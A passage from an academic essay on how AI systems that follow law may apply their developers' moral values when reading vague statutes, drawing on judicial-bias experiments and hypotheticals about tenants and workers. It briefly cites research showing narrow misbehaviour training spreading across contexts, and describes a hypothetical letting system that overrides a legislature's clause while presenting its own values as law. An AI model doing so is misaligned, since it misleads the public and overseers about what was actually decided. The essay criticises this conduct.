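The warning applies to the renewal fee. The legislature didn't say what it meant by "unfair", and the company didn't say what it meant when it wrote that its model should be fair. If the agent uses the company's word to interpret the legislature's, its answer may depend on something neither decided, such as whether tenants or landlords wrote more of the relevant training text.

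More specific principles would leave less to the model's judgment, but they might not control all the effects of finetuning. Caputo cites *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow context made it behave badly in others. If moral dispositions spread like this, a company that trained a model only on how to talk to customers might also change how it reads a housing statute, without anyone having considered housing law.

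### Do judges' outlooks change how they read statutes?

An interpreter can have moral views without those views changing how it reads the law. Researchers have studied the influence of moral views on legal readings for longer in people than in models, and the results for judges are more mixed than their critics or defenders might expect.

About three-quarters of Americans think judges decide partly on their personal political views, according to polls that Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues cite in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). Many scholars agree, because judges' votes correlate with their politics. Kahan and colleagues object that these correlations come from litigated cases, which are more likely than other disputes to divide judges, and that researchers often count disagreements about legal method as political ones.

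Their own study was an experiment with 1,554 participants, including 253 state judges, roughly half from trial courts and half from appeals courts. Everyone decided two cases about ambiguous statutes. In one, a law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in one on the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers who wanted the water for themselves while they built a fence to keep people out.

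In the second case, a police officer leaked confidential information about a job applicant to a family planning center. The center provided information about abortion in one version and counseled women against abortion in the other. In both, the applicant was secretly an activist from the opposing side of the abortion debate. The statute punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on such leaks, and the question was whether the officer had to know that the ban existed.

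Neither change affects what the statutes mean. After ruling, the participants answered four questions about their outlook, such as whether society would be better off if wealth were more equal. The researchers could then measure how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that result suited their outlook than when it went against it.

Members of the public interpreted the law to suit their own outlook. Among those who favored social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the littering law, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. Among people with the opposite outlook, the figures were 52% and 74%. The table gives the average effect over both cases, with the margin of error at 95% confidence. A negative number means people leaned slightly against the result that suited their outlook.

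| Group | Participants | Average shift toward the congenial result |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 800 | 22 points (± 6) |
| Law students | 284 | 12 points (± 14) |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 points (± 14) |
| Judges | 253 | −5 points (± 12) |

The judges disagreed about climate change and marijuana along the same lines as everyone else, so they didn't simply have mild opinions. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience teach people which features of a case matter, and that this protects them from bias when they reason about law but not when they reason about other things. Dictionaries and grammar didn't settle what the statutes meant, yet clear majorities of judges chose the same reading in both versions of each case, so ambiguous wording doesn't necessarily make a case hard for someone who knows how courts usually handle it.

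The experiment is good evidence against a large bias, but it can't rule out a small one, because the results were only 2.7 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a 5-point bias.

More importantly for Dworkin's theory, the test detects only readings that change with the identity of the party. Ben would forbid the renewal fee whether the landlord was a church or a hedge fund. He and Ana would both pass, even though their moral views would keep leading them to opposite results.

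Kahan and colleagues recognize this limit. They discuss an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges' political views didn't affect their rulings on whether to admit evidence about the death penalty. The same judges tended to follow their political views when they ruled on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues don't consider this second finding evidence of bias, because the constitutional question requires a moral judgment and judges with different politics will naturally make different ones. That may be the right way to use the word "bias", but the democratic objection to moral readings is about rulings of just this kind, and the one experiment they describe found that judges' values did matter in such rulings.

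### Sympathy and precedent

A second group of experiments tests whether judges respond to law or to their feelings about a defendant. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, but the differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant. Spamann and Klöhn separately varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction or counted against it.

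The rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, which discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy.

The experiment had only 32 judges, about 16 for each defendant, so the size of the effect is uncertain, even though the effect was unlikely to be chance. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, later tested 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and India, and again found no effect of precedent. But when Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case, they found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. Sympathy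 may matter more when judges decide a war criminal's prison term than when they decide a driver's damages, or the first result may have been partly luck.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same materials. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and the reverse was true for the students. In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, however, students were more open than judges to an irrelevant influence. That experiment tested the effect of a clash between cultural groups, while the 2024 study tested sympathy for an individual, so experience on the bench might reduce the first influence and increase the second.

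For anyone who wants to check how an interpreter reached a result, the most troubling finding is probably that the war crimes judges' written reasons didn't reflect what influenced their decisions. A lawyer who read only their opinions would have thought that the precedent mattered and the defendant's character didn't, when roughly the reverse was true.

### The same case, with a model as judge

AI models are already helping to interpret legal texts. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), a report on a lecture by law professor Eric Posner. The model's answer didn't decide the case.

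Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and varied the defendant and the precedent as Spamann and Klöhn had. The model's decisions were strongly affected by the precedent but not by the defendant's character, so the model behaved like the students rather than the judges.

They then tried to make it behave more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes some of the prompts. One asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Even when the model mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

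The summary suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The experiment can't show that, because pretraining or finetuning could have produced the same behavior, and a few failed prompts don't distinguish between these explanations. For instance, OpenAI might have trained the model to ignore irrelevant personal characteristics when making decisions. More finetuning might also have changed the behavior that the prompts failed to change.

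Posner's explanation, in the April 2026 lecture, is that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in judges' opinions. This fits well with the human experiments. If judges don't write down that they felt sorry for a defendant, a model trained on their opinions will learn to cite precedents but not to weigh sympathy. Pretraining data also includes novels and newspapers that express plenty of sympathy, but they rarely present it as a reason to reverse a conviction.

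Posner also described a newer experiment on choice of law, the rules that determine which place's law governs a dispute involving more than one. The human comparison appears to be the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann used. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes. The formalism seen in the war crimes case therefore extends to a second kind of case, though both experiments come from the same research program.

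Posner regards the model's adherence to precedent as a weakness, and asks whether anyone would want law students to be judges. The answer depends on what judges ought to do, and someone who shares Scalia's worry about judges' moral intuitions might reasonably prefer the model. The summary assumes that experienced judges are generally better at judging than students, and so treats their departures from precedent as wisdom. But in the war crimes case, the judges were swayed by legally irrelevant facts, which was not obviously wise.

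These results are less reassuring for the renewal fee case than they look. A model that ignores the landlord's charm avoids a mistake that Dworkin would also condemn, since being likable gives nobody a legal right. A model that follows precedent closely gives a lot of weight to fit, which helps when the precedents favor one answer. But in Ana and Ben's case, the concealment reading explained only one more decision than the overcharging reading. A formalist could prefer the concealment reading because of that extra decision, or could decide that both readings fit well enough and look for another reason to choose. Neither experiment tested how a model handles such a close choice. Both used legal questions with fairly definite answers, and the war crimes briefs focused on a single issue that Spamann and Klöhn had picked because it was easy to understand.

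Dworkin leaves the interpreter to judge how much weight to give precedent. If a model gives precedent great weight because of how a company trained it, then training has already influenced the reading, even if the model never has to decide what landlords owe tenants.

### Consistency and neutrality

Models' moral views would be hard to pin down if their readings varied as much as people's do. Recent evidence is mixed. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) asked models how ordinary English speakers would understand a legal text in a particular dispute. Changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Such a model could tell the landlord that "unfair" covers the renewal fee when asked a yes-or-no question, but say the opposite when asked to choose from a list.

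*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which came ten months later, found that people disagree with one another much more than models do. The models' results converged across different model families, settings and prompt wordings. The paper also cites several recent studies in which models accurately simulated people's answers to legal tasks.

The later result deserves more weight as a description of current models, because legal performance has improved along with general ability. *Generative Gap Filling* notes that scores on LegalBench, a large set of legal tests, largely track a model's overall ability. But the two papers may have asked different kinds of questions, and models that agree about most contracts or policies could still be erratic about a few hard ones. GPT-4o held to precedent when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy, but a model that resists a direct instruction like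 that might still change its answer if someone rearranged the question.

Even if models really do agree, they could agree because they all learned the same values. Their agreement can still look like the fulfillment of the hope of making law so precise that the judge's subjectivity would hardly matter. Some legal thinkers have held this hope since at least Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, and Coan and Surden (2025) remark that the seeming neutrality and objectivity of models' legal analysis recalls it.

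If 1,000 disputes over the same renewal fee go to judges, half of whom think like Ana and half like Ben, about 500 of the fees will stand, and the losers can fairly complain that the result depended on who heard the case. If AI models decide the disputes instead, all 1,000 fees will stand if every model ranks the readings as Ana does, and none will if every model ranks them as Ben does. The rulings would be consistent either way, but every one would depend on a moral view that many citizens reject.

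Models may share some values because their developers train them on much of the same public text and publish overlapping principles. But their agreement could also come from something harmless, such as reading the precedents more carefully than people do. Neither counting how often models agree nor reading the reasons they give can separate these explanations. Posner warned in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what motivates its decision, and the war crimes judges show that the same is true of people. Posner would still rather leave a close call to a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

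None of the experiments with models changed a model's moral views to see whether its legal readings changed too. A researcher could test this by finetuning two copies of one model on examples unrelated to housing or law. One copy would be trained on Ana's principle, that people should keep to terms they had a chance to read, and the other on Ben's, that nobody should pay a lot for nearly nothing. Both copies would then get the same statute and the same past decisions. In some cases the record would clearly favor one reading, and in others it would leave two readings almost level. If the copies disagreed only where the readings were almost level, their moral views would be working as Dworkin thought a judge's should. If they also disagreed where the record was clear, finetuning would be overriding the law, and a company could change what a statute meant in practice without mentioning the statute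 in training.

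## Whether moral interpretation by an AI undercuts the democratic argument for law

Suppose an AI system finds tenants for most of the landlords in a city where a statute forbids refusing a tenant "on unreasonable grounds". Rosa applies for an apartment. She can afford the rent and has good references, but she was convicted of burglary twelve years ago, when she was nineteen. The landlord has told the system to turn away anyone with a criminal record if the law allows it. The system's designers built it to follow the law and to interpret statutes by Dworkin's method, choosing the morally best of the readings that fit.

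The democratic argument for aligning AI to law relies on the premise that an AI that follows the law acts on what democratic lawmaking has settled. Whether that premise is true of Rosa's application depends on what else is in the legal record.

### Three versions of Rosa's application

Suppose first that precedent settles the point. Appeals courts have ruled in a dozen cases that a conviction more than ten years old is an unreasonable ground for refusing a tenant, and no court has ruled otherwise. The system has to treat Rosa like any other applicant. Its training might have inclined it to think that landlords should choose their tenants freely, or that everyone deserves a second chance, but it would do the same thing either way, as long as it requires its reading of the law to fit past rulings to a sensible degree. The rule that old convictions don't count came from the legislature, which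 passed the statute, and from judges, who applied it in public and whose rulings the legislature has left alone. Some of the rule's moral content came from judges, so its authority isn't purely electoral, but none came from the system or the company that made it.

Now suppose no court has ruled on convictions. Courts have rejected refusals based on an applicant's accent and upheld refusals based on unpaid rent. Two readings of "unreasonable" fit these cases equally well. On the relevance reading, a ground is unreasonable if it has no bearing on how the applicant will behave as a tenant. On the fresh-start reading, it is also unreasonable to hold an offense against people who have served their sentence. Suppose tenants with an old burglary conviction fall behind on the rent slightly more often than others. The landlord may then refuse Rosa under the relevance reading but not under the fresh-start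 reading. The system picks the reading it ranks higher morally, and that ranking comes from its training.

Even here, the statute and the rulings limit how the system can read the law. The landlord can't refuse Rosa because of her accent, whatever the system's moral views, and the system can't adopt a reading that lets landlords refuse anyone they dislike. Legislators and judges narrowed the choice to two readings, but they didn't choose between them, and whether Rosa gets the apartment depends on that choice.

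In a third version, the legislature did choose. Its members disagreed about how many years an old conviction should count, and they voted for a clause that lets landlords treat any conviction from the past fifteen years as a reasonable ground for refusal. The system finds this clause hard to reconcile with the rest of the law, which helps people with convictions find work and training. It concludes that the law as a whole looks morally better if the clause covers only people who are still dangerous, and it tells the landlord that he may not refuse Rosa. The system has acted against the legislature's decision while describing this as following the law. A judge who did this would be exercising something close to strong judicial review. The democratic objection to judges doing so applies at least as strongly to a letting system, which holds no judicial office.

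The system could have helped Rosa without misdescribing the law, because the clause permits landlords to refuse her but doesn't require it. *A Catholic View of Protestant Argument in Law* (Lakin, 2025) discusses a dispute about a much graver case, the American Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery in another state. Dworkin held that the Act was valid law but too unjust to enforce. The constitutional theorist Trevor Allan objects that Dworkin can't consistently say this. Allan argues that if justice helps determine what the law is, judges have to consider it when deciding what the Act means or whether it is law at all, and can't bring it in afterward as a reason not to enforce valid law.

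Although Allan may be right about the logic of Dworkin's theory, Dworkin's answer is the better model for an AI system because it separates what the law is from whether to help carry it out. If the system tells the landlord that the law lets him refuse Rosa but that it won't help him do so, people can see what the legislature decided and argue about whether the company should have built the system that way. A system that tells him the law forbids the refusal attributes the company's values to the legislature.

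### An interpreter that binds nobody

The democratic objection is probably weaker against an AI system than against a judge. Boeglin separates legal alignment from the debate about whether AI should replace human judges in hard cases. A legally aligned system uses law only to guide its own conduct and doesn't resolve disputes in a way that binds other people, so Boeglin thinks it doesn't raise the same procedural concerns. Officials will enforce a judge's ruling that a fee is unfair, whereas the letting system merely declines to reject Rosa when it concludes that the statute protects her. The landlord can stop using the system, and a court that later hears the dispute doesn't have to defer to its reading.

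Anyone who has to obey a vague statute must interpret it. Boeglin cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's distinction between conduct rules, which guide the public's behavior, and decision rules, which tell officials how to apply the conduct rules. Boeglin uses the distinction to discuss what an AI system can learn about ethics from a statute, but it also bears on who has authority to interpret one. A ban on unreasonable refusals is partly a conduct rule for landlords and letting agents. By enacting it, the legislature left them to judge what is reasonable before any court did. A human letting agent who thought hard about whether old convictions justified a refusal would be doing what the statute requires, and wouldn't be taking over anyone else's role.

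Dworkin had a more ambitious version of this idea. In *Law's Empire*, he says people should take a "protestant" attitude to the law, which makes each citizen responsible for working out which principles their society has committed itself to and what those principles require in new circumstances. Lakin also quotes an earlier book in which Dworkin says that a citizen owes allegiance to the law, "not to any particular person's view on what the law is".

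This doesn't give every citizen the last word. In a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin accepted that some department of government must have the final say on what law the state will enforce, to avoid anarchy. But he also wrote that "no judicial decision is necessarily the right decision". *Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* applies a similar argument to Americans who disobeyed the draft laws. Because it was unclear whether those laws were valid, it was hard to accuse people who followed their own judgment of behaving unfairly.

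Dworkin's method of interpretation extends easily beyond judges because institutions play little part in it. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (Dorf on Law, 2013) calls it "highly de-institutionalized", since Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, decides alone and doesn't need to persuade other judges, let alone ordinary citizens. If a landlord may interpret a statute himself or hire someone to do it for him, it's not obvious why he shouldn't be allowed to use software.

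Dworkin never took that last step, and the comparison with citizens is weaker than it looks. People who resisted the draft reached their own conclusions, risked prison for them, and decided only how they themselves would act. Rosa's landlord could claim the same freedom if he had decided for himself what is reasonable. Instead, he left the question to a system whose moral views come from a company's training process, and the company has never considered Rosa's case either. The argument for respecting people's own judgment of the law doesn't clearly apply when no person has judged the question.

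### When one reading governs every application

Suppose the city's landlords use human letting agents, who are evenly split on whether the statute lets a landlord refuse a tenant because of an old conviction. Rosa applies for five apartments through five agents who decide independently. The chance that all five refuse her because of her conviction is one in 32, or about 3%. If the same AI model handles all five applications and reads the statute the same way each time, either all five landlords can refuse her on that ground or none can. A harsh reading by one human agent would lose Rosa one apartment, but the same reading by a widely used model could keep her out of most of the city.

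The number of cases may also change what sort of decision the system is making. In a footnote, Waldron says Dworkin persuaded him that majority voting isn't the right way to settle every question of justice. If a lifeboat is overcrowded, the passengers shouldn't vote on which of them to throw overboard, but they could fairly vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. Waldron was discussing legislatures and courts, but his point can also apply to AI. The city's voters have a claim to decide the general rule about old convictions, though not Rosa's individual application, and a model that gives the same answer to every applicant like Rosa has in effect made a general rule. This seems the strongest reason to take the democratic objection seriously here, even though the system has no official power.

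It also weakens the argument that the legislature left the question to letting agents. Legislators who leave thousands of people to interpret a word like "unreasonable" can expect them to disagree, much as the public does. No single view then prevails until a court rules. The legislators may not have intended to leave the interpretation to one model, which might not have existed when they voted.

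The system's reading doesn't legally bind Rosa, but she still can't move in. A court ruling in her favor next year won't help much if she needs a home by the end of the month. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for computer systems that exercise power by determining "what we may know, what we may have, and what our options will be". *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) applies this idea to systems run by private companies as well as governments.

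Courts can correct only the readings that somebody challenges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model turns away 10,000 people in a year because of old convictions. One in ten finds out the reason, and one in fifty of those goes to court. That makes 20 lawsuits, and the landlords may settle most of them before a judge rules on what "unreasonable" means.

The few corrections that happen will probably favor landlords. If the model reads the statute generously, landlords will notice, because they'll get tenants they didn't want. They pay for the system, so they can complain to the company or switch to a competitor. Rosa isn't a customer, and may never learn which system assessed her. Over several years, this could push the model toward a reading that suits landlords, even if nobody at the company intended it. Judges have biases too, but a landlord who loses in court usually can't switch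 to a different court.

Boeglin describes two ways the law might classify an AI system, as a substitute for the person it replaces or as a dangerous but useful tool. Ethical questions about a substitute look mostly private, to be settled between the system and its user, whereas society has a strong interest in limiting the harm a dangerous tool does to outsiders. Boeglin says the choice isn't binary, and the letting system has features of both. For the landlord, it replaces a human letting agent, but for Rosa it is closer to a machine that somebody else chose and that can hurt her if it goes wrong. Boeglin's point that a system guides only its own conduct is therefore more convincing for an assistant that books hotel rooms than for one that controls access to housing.

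The table compares the letting system with a judge and with a citizen who reads the statute before renting out a spare room.

| | Judge | Citizen | AI letting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the interpreter the job? | The state | Nobody; everyone has to do it | Landlords, choosing among companies' products |
| Whom does the reading affect? | The parties, and later parties if it becomes a precedent | People who want the room | Everyone who applies through the system |
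| Does the reading have legal force? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can correct it? | Higher courts and the legislature | Courts, if somebody sues | Courts, if somebody sues, and the company at any time |
| Does the public see the reasons? | Usually | Rarely | Only if the company or the law arranges it |

The system has no more legal power than the citizen, so the democratic objection to official coercion doesn't apply to it. But its readings can affect as many people as an appeals court's, which leaves the objection to one unelected interpreter settling a disputed moral question for a whole population.

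### Whose principles fill the gap

Abiri argues that the authority AI systems already exercise lacks legitimacy in two ways. One is an opacity deficit, because people can't find out how a complex model reached a particular decision. The other is a political community deficit, because a model takes no part in the public argument through which a community comes to regard the law as its own.

Abiri's main example is Anthropic's earlier constitution for its Claude models. Publishing it makes the system as a whole less opaque, since anyone can read and criticize its principles. But it does little to explain individual decisions, and it does not reduce the political community deficit. The company chose the principles, so everyone else has to trust it with political choices. Anthropic acknowledged "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values". Abiri compares the constitution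 to Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts but gets its authority from Facebook, however fair its procedures are.

A system that follows the law avoids part of this criticism. When precedent settles Rosa's case, she may still struggle to find out how the model reached its answer, but the rule it applied came from her own political community. When two readings fit equally well, the company's principles help choose between them, and the criticism applies fully to that choice. Abiri writes about principles that companies adopt openly. Extending the criticism to principles that affect how a model reads a statute is a fairly small step, because in both cases a private company has settled a public question.

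The hidden version is worse in one respect, because people may mistake the system's moral view for the law. Abiri draws on sociological research showing that new organizations imitate established ones to gain acceptance, and argues that a company that calls its principles a "constitution" borrows some of the respect people have for real constitutions. A company whose system presents its own moral reading as the law may borrow even more. Boeglin sees it as an advantage of legal alignment that people may accept an AI system's refusal more readily when it gives legal reasons instead of purely ethical ones. That is an advantage when the law requires the refusal. But suppose two readings fit, the system's values favor the relevance reading, and the system tells Rosa only that the law allows landlords to reject her. She will probably blame the legislature, which never decided the question. If the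 company had announced a policy on old convictions, she would at least know to complain to the company.

Abiri's worry about political community draws on the legal scholar Robert Post, who holds that people trust judges partly because judges belong to the community their rulings help to shape, whereas AI "cannot be a member of any human community". On this view, a model would lack that source of trust even if the public had written its principles.

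Abiri illustrates this with Delphi, a research system trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from people across the United States. When asked about killing a tyrant, Delphi said it was wrong, but it could not reflect on the question as a person would. The example is dated, since current models can set out the arguments about tyrannicide at length, but Post's point doesn't depend on how well a model argues. Unlike a model, a judge who lives in the city will have to live under the rule about old convictions and hear what the neighbors think of it.

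A foreign company that owns apartments in the city has to decide what the statute requires, and nobody objects to its doing so. The point about membership is therefore more plausible if it means that outsiders can interpret a community's law in order to comply with it, but can't speak for the community about what its principles are. Dworkin's argument about citizens seems to need this distinction too. Lakin points out that Dworkin's "protestant" citizens argue both with their community and in its name, and thinks they should therefore respect other people's readings when these are reasonable and in good faith. The letting system lacks a citizen's standing to argue in the community's name, but it can still read the statute as the foreign company does, in order to avoid breaking it.

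### Would better moral judgment be enough?

Suppose that human letting agents get 70% of doubtful applications right and the model gets 90% right. Using the model would then wrong 200 fewer people in every 1,000 such applications. In Waldron's terms, this is a weighty outcome-related reason for using it. *In Defense of Judicial Review* argues that critics of courts need to show that better results don't outweigh the loss of procedural legitimacy. By extension, critics of AI interpreters need to show this too, not just point out that nobody elected the model.

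But somebody has to decide which answers were right. An examiner who accepts the fresh-start reading will give low marks to a model that uses the relevance reading, and vice versa. Waldron says that people on both sides of a disagreement need to be able to accept the reasons for choosing a decision procedure, or the choice will restart the disagreement. A test that assumes one reading of "unreasonable" fails this requirement.

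Some general evidence about how a model interprets law could count in its favor even among people who disagree about old convictions. For example, a model can check every precedent, and GPT-4o was less swayed by sympathy than the judges in the war crimes case. But this evidence mostly shows that a model applies a given reading carefully. It can't show which of two equally fitting readings is morally right, which is what Rosa's case depends on.

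Even if everyone agreed that the model had better moral judgment, there would still be reasons to object to how the decision was made. Waldron gives the example of national self-determination. Each society has a reason to settle its disagreements about rights through its own political system, rather than have a neighboring government or a former colonial power dictate the answers. Some people think international human rights bodies should sometimes override this reason, but few deny that it matters. It would presumably still matter if the former colonial power had wiser officials. When a model trained by a foreign company effectively sets a city's rule about old convictions, the same problem arises, though it is milder because landlords chose to use the model and the legislature can overrule it.

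According to Lakin, the legal philosopher Dimitrios Kyritsis thinks people can stay loyal to a legal system that sometimes treats them unjustly if they have some assurance that it reliably assigns decisions to the right institutions. People can lose that assurance when the wrong institution decides. Rosa could lose a vote about old convictions, or a court case, and still think the system was basically sound. That would be harder if the question had never come before an institution with the job of answering it.

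Waldron's losing citizen asked why these people got to decide, and the answer differs in each version of Rosa's case. If precedent settles the case, the loser can learn that an elected legislature passed the statute and public courts interpreted it. If two readings fit, that answer explains why there were only two, but not why the system picked one over the other. If the system overrides the clause on fifteen-year-old convictions, the landlord will ask why a vote his side won didn't count. Better moral judgment might be a good reason for the legislature to give an AI system some authority over such cases, but until it does, the company has no more authority to decide them than an economist who has worked out the ideal inheritance tax has to impose it.

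### How much of the argument survives

An AI's moral views may decide only a small share of its cases. Suppose the letting system handles 10,000 applications a year. In 9,600, every plausible reading of the statute gives the same answer, and in another 300, a precedent settles the matter. In the remaining 100, two readings fit equally well and give different answers. Moral ranking then decides 1% of the applications, and whether the system prefers the relevance reading or the fresh-start reading makes no difference to the rest. If the system's moral views decided most applications, Hernandez Delgado's claim that legal alignment turns back into value alignment would support the conclusion that the democratic argument fails completely.

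These numbers are invented, and good evidence about the real proportion is scarce. Boeglin argues that lawyers agree about what is legal much more than people agree about what is ethical, and cites federal court statistics in which appeals courts upheld more than 90% of trial courts' decisions. The figure is only a rough guide. It may overstate agreement, because appeals courts often defer to trial judges on points they might have decided differently. But people tend to go to court when the answer is in doubt, so lawyers probably agree even more about everyday questions. The doubtful cases may be few, but they tend to be ones where the public is divided and where the person affected, like Rosa, has few other options.

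The pessimistic conclusion could instead rest on a stricter principle, that any moral judgment by an interpreter removes the law's democratic authority. But that principle would also apply to courts, so it would be an objection to vague statutes in general and give no special reason to keep AI systems from following them.

A more moderate conclusion is that the democratic argument holds only for settled law. This fits the version of Rosa's case with a dozen precedents, and its advantage is that nobody needs to defend the system's moral views. But interpreters have to judge which questions are settled. A system that readily dismisses precedents as mistakes will treat more questions as open than one that requires a close fit with them, so the company could increase the number of unsettled questions without meaning to.

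The restriction to settled law also throws away something useful. When two readings fit, the system still has to do something with Rosa's application. Suppose there are five policies it could follow:

- Let landlords refuse anyone they dislike.
- Let them refuse anyone with any conviction, however trivial or old.
- Let them refuse people whose convictions are relevant to being a tenant.
- Forbid them to refuse people who have served their sentences.
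- Forbid them to consider anything about an applicant except income.

A company guided only by its own values could choose any of the five policies. The statute rules out letting landlords refuse anyone they dislike. Suppose the precedents rule out two more. They forbid refusals over irrelevant convictions, and they exclude the income-only policy because courts have let landlords consider unpaid rent. The company's values would still influence the choice between the remaining two, but the company could not choose the other three. If the system ignored the law whenever the law left some doubt, these limits would no longer constrain the choice.

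This supports the conclusion that a system that reads the law morally, within the limits of fit, carries more democratic input than one guided by company values alone. Boeglin made the same kind of comparison in reply to complaints about unrepresentative legislatures, and although that reply wasn't about flaws in interpretation, it extends to them. A defender then needs a weaker premise about settled decisions, that a law-following system acts on more of what democratic lawmaking has settled than a system that follows only its maker's values. This is enough because the original conclusion was only that law has the better claim to guide an AI system.

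The weaker premise is still false for a system that overrides clear decisions. If the letting system can set aside the clause on fifteen-year-old convictions whenever its moral ranking is strong enough, the statute doesn't reliably rule out any of the five policies. The system would then follow the company's values but describe them in legal terms, which is arguably worse than following them openly. So the comparative argument depends on how closely the system requires a reading to fit the law, which is currently decided by the company that builds it.

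Even if moral interpretation is better than applying the company's values, other ways of reading the statute might also leave the company with even less influence. For instance, the system could interpret it by considering what the legislators were trying to prevent. Boeglin suggests that a system might defer to the ethical views of the person it works for when the law doesn't settle a question. In Rosa's case, that would let the landlord, rather than the company, choose between the two readings. He is at least a citizen who has to obey the statute, but he has already said that he doesn't want tenants with criminal records.

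## Ways to limit an AI's moral discretion in reading law

Suppose a statute forbids employers to change a worker's shift "without reasonable notice", and a supermarket chain uses an AI system to draw up its schedules. On Wednesday, a manager asks the system to move Dana's Sunday shift to Saturday. Dana looks after her disabled father and has to book a paid aide a week ahead. Courts have decided three cases under the statute. They held that seven days' notice was enough for a cashier, that one day was too little for a bus driver whose employer had planned badly, and that one day was enough for a nurse whose hospital was dealing with a flood. No court has ruled on three days' notice, which is what Dana would get.

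A system using Dworkin's full method would look for the morally best account of reasonable notice, and its answer would depend partly on its training. Its designers could instead restrict it to the statute's words, to comparisons with decided cases, or to an estimate of what the community believes. They could also have it refer the question to a person. Each of these methods still requires someone to make a moral judgment, but it may be someone with a better claim to decide than an AI company.

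### Text and canons of construction

A text-first system receives the statute, any definitions in it, and a ranked list of canons of construction, the conventional rules lawyers use to resolve doubtful wording. It reads words in their ordinary sense and turns to the canons only when that leaves more than one meaning. Boeglin mentions the canon that an ambiguous term in a contract is read against the party that wrote it. Suppose Dana's contract with a store lets it change her shifts "at short notice", which could mean a day or a week. The store wrote the contract, so the system would require a week's notice, without working out what employers owe employees. Courts made the moral judgment long ago that whoever drafts a contract is responsible for its vagueness.

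Canons for reading statutes can conflict. American courts have traditionally given a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties and a broad reading to laws that protect people. A statute that fines employers to protect workers falls under both canons, so somebody has to rank them before an AI system can use them. A legislature could do this openly. If a company does it, its staff will have decided in advance whether employers or workers win the doubtful cases under every such law.

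Even a good ranking would leave some words open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes Hart's point that canons can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they are themselves general rules that need interpretation. No canon will settle how many days count as "reasonable notice". Boeglin points out that an assistant also couldn't learn from canons that a user who wants to "give to a good candidate" means to give money, though language models can often work this out from context. Better language skills help resolve doubt about what somebody meant, but they help much less when legislators chose a moral word and left it open.

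A text-first system can also go wrong when the words are clear. Caputo's *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) discusses how Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would apply to an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, and to an army truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. A park keeper would let the ambulance in. A text-first system would do so only if somebody had written the exception beforehand, or if its designers let it consider the ban's purpose, which would give it back some discretion.

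Courts have used canons of interpretation for centuries, and a developer could put a ranked list of them in a model's prompt, so this is probably the easiest limit to try. It will help most with statutes that have detailed wording, and it will help Dana least.

### Narrow analogy

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges should mostly reason from one case to the next and avoid general moral theory. A judge finds a narrow principle that explains a few past decisions and applies it to the new case. People who disagree about the underlying principles can often still agree on the result, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Three judges might agree that the bus driver needed more than a day's notice, one because workers deserve respect, another because high staff turnover is wasteful, and the third because family life matters. In his New Republic review of Dworkin's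 *Justice in Robes*, Sunstein gives the example of Americans who disagree about what "equal protection of the laws" means but now agree that the government can't discriminate against women.

A system that worked this way would receive the decided cases, find the closest one, and give the narrowest reason that explains it. The moral judgment would come mainly from the judges who decided those cases. But finding the closest case is hard. Three days is nearer to the bus driver's one day than to the cashier's seven, and the store, like the bus company, had no emergency. However, Dana works on a checkout, like the cashier. And if what matters is whether the worker can still rearrange her life, the system needs to know about her father, and no precedent involves anyone like him.

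Dworkin objected to Sunstein that "analogies without principles are blind". He asked which analogy a court should use for an early abortion, since it is like infanticide in some ways, like having an appendix out in others, and like destroying a work of art in others. A judge can't choose among these without a view about what makes abortion right or wrong.

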